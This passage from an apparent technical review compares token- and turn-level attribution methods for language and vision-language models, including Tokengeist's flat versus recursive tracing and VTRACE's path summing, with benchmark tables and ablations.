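The deletion scores fit this explanation. On the chain of four assignments, information flow routes recovered only a third as much evidence as FlashTrace in the original table, but had a better RISE score (0.102 compared with 0.110). The tokens this method ranked above the labelled evidence probably did affect the response.

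The ranking changes similarly on HotpotQA. In the original table, FlashTrace had the highest recovery rate, at 38.4%, compared with 26.8% for information flow routes and 18.9% for AttnLRP. On Liang and colleagues' all-or-nothing test, AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 examples, DeltaTrace and information flow routes on 41 each, and FlashTrace on 36.

### Tokengeist: flat and recursive tracing compared

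Tokengeist, from July 2026, gives a cleaner comparison of methods with and without tracing. Tang and colleagues ran each base method once on a statement in a conversation (flat attribution), then ran it recursively. Both versions used the same code, with a maximum of one step for flat attribution and eight for recursive tracing.

The conversations come from ConFETTI and TauBench, two collections in which a model uses tools such as booking systems. Edge F1 measures how well the predicted links between turns match those in a reference graph, and penalises both missing and extra links. Source recall is the share of the original sources found. These are percentages averaged over four models:

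| Base method and dataset | Edge F1, flat | Edge F1, recursive | Source recall, flat | Source recall, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, ConFETTI | 38.4 | 70.3 | 33.7 | 91.9 |
| Average attention, TauBench | 18.8 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 86.9 |
| AT2, ConFETTI | 40.2 | 72.4 | 39.1 | 92.5 |
| AT2, TauBench | 18.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| AttnTrace, ConFETTI | 24.5 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 86.6 |
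| AttnTrace, TauBench | 11.8 | 20.8 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

AttnTrace averages attention over many random subsets of the context. Recursion improved both measures for every base method, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Flat attribution can draw links only from the statement itself, so it cannot reproduce a link between two earlier turns. It also returns at most three turns, while the recursive graphs contained about 7 turns on average for ConFETTI and 18 for TauBench. A stricter test of source recall would let flat attribution return as many turns as the recursive version.

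Some of the gain also comes from a rule that involves no attribution. When tracing reaches the result of a tool call, Tokengeist links that result to the turn in which the model made the call. Adding only this rule to flat average attention raised its Edge F1 on ConFETTI from 38.4% to 56.7%, which is more than half of the full gain. On TauBench, where the chains are longer, the rule accounted for about a third of the Edge F1 gain and less than one point of the gain in source recall. Recursion therefore matters most for reaching the original source in long chains.

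Longer chains also tend to reach further back in the conversation, so Tang and colleagues separated the effect of chain length from that of distance. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the statement, flat attention found 65% of those one link away, 30% of those two or three links away, and none of those more than three links away. The recursive version found about 90% in each group. Flat attribution therefore gets worse with more intermediate steps, even when the source is nearby.

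A method can achieve high source recall by following related text, whether or not the model relied on that text. One control scores each earlier sentence only by its similarity in meaning to the statement, using nothing from inside the model. Adding recursion raised its source recall on TauBench from 39.8% to 76.5%, but raised its Edge F1 only from 10.3% to 14.7%.

The reference graphs don't show what the model relied on either. Language models produced them, and Tang and colleagues say their metrics measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causal graph. In the main TauBench tests, the attributions come from small open models reading conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote, so they describe how the small models use the text, not how GPT-4.1 used it. To address this, Tang and colleagues had two of the small models rewrite the assistant's turns and then attribute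 their own text to its sources. On the statements whose sources survived the rewriting, recursion still raised the Edge F1 of average attention by 27 to 31 points.

### VTRACE and the value of longer paths

VTRACE, from September 2026, applies path summing to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Yuan and colleagues calculate a direct weight between every pair of tokens. At each layer, they measure how closely the earlier token's contribution aligns with the update that attention makes to the later token. For input tokens, they subtract the average contribution of all image patches or all text tokens before measuring this, so that the weight reflects what is specific to each token. They then add up all the paths, much as CAGE does.

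A final step puts image and text scores on a common scale. It measures how far the response's log-probability falls when padding replaces the image, the text or both, and splits the joint effect with Shapley values:

image share of the effect = ½ × (fall without image + fall without both − fall without text)

If removing the image causes a fall of 10, removing the text a fall of 20, and removing both a fall of 40, the image gets 15 and the text gets 25. VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by the same factor, which keeps their order, so that the image and text totals have a ratio of 15 to 25.

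Yuan and colleagues explained complete responses from Qwen3-VL-8B on six sets of visual questions. Averaging the scores for image and text tokens together over the six sets gives:

| Method | RISE insertion (higher is better) | RISE deletion (lower is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| FlashTrace | 0.573 | 0.224 | 0.360 |
| AttnLRP | 0.549 | 0.240 | 0.371 |
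| Information flow routes | 0.536 | 0.249 | 0.404 |
| FlowTracer | 0.526 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the average deletion score by 18.0% over the best other method on each dataset. FlowTracer, which traces a flow of attention towards the answer, may be at a disadvantage because this test scores the entire response. The method assumes a localised answer region, according to *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which introduced it.

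An ablation supports path summing more directly. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from VTRACE, the combined deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273 and the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470. Removing the image-text scaling worsened them only to 0.200 and 0.602. Path summing also helped when they ranked image patches alone.

VTRACE and DeltaTrace both explain whole responses, so the difference between these gains and DeltaTrace's results probably comes from the starting scores. VTRACE's direct weight covers one token's contribution to another within single layers, so it leaves out information that travels through the hidden states of a third token. Path summing restores some of those routes. DeltaTrace's backward pass already includes such routes, as does any method that masks a source and reruns the model. How much tracing helps therefore depends on what the base method leaves out.

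The number of steps that helps also varies by method. FlashTrace's RISE score became slightly worse after one hop, but VTRACE's results improved as it included longer paths. Direct weights gave the image 0.7% of the answer's attribution, and this share rose to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. The two methods define a step differently. A FlashTrace hop merges all the reasoning into one weighted span, while a VTRACE link joins two individual tokens.

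By default, VTRACE does not discount long paths. Yuan and colleagues found that this worked best on their benchmarks, so the choice may partly reflect the test data. When they added path summing to a second base method, information flow routes, a discount of about one half per link gave the best overall results. Longer paths can therefore help both methods, but the best discount differs.
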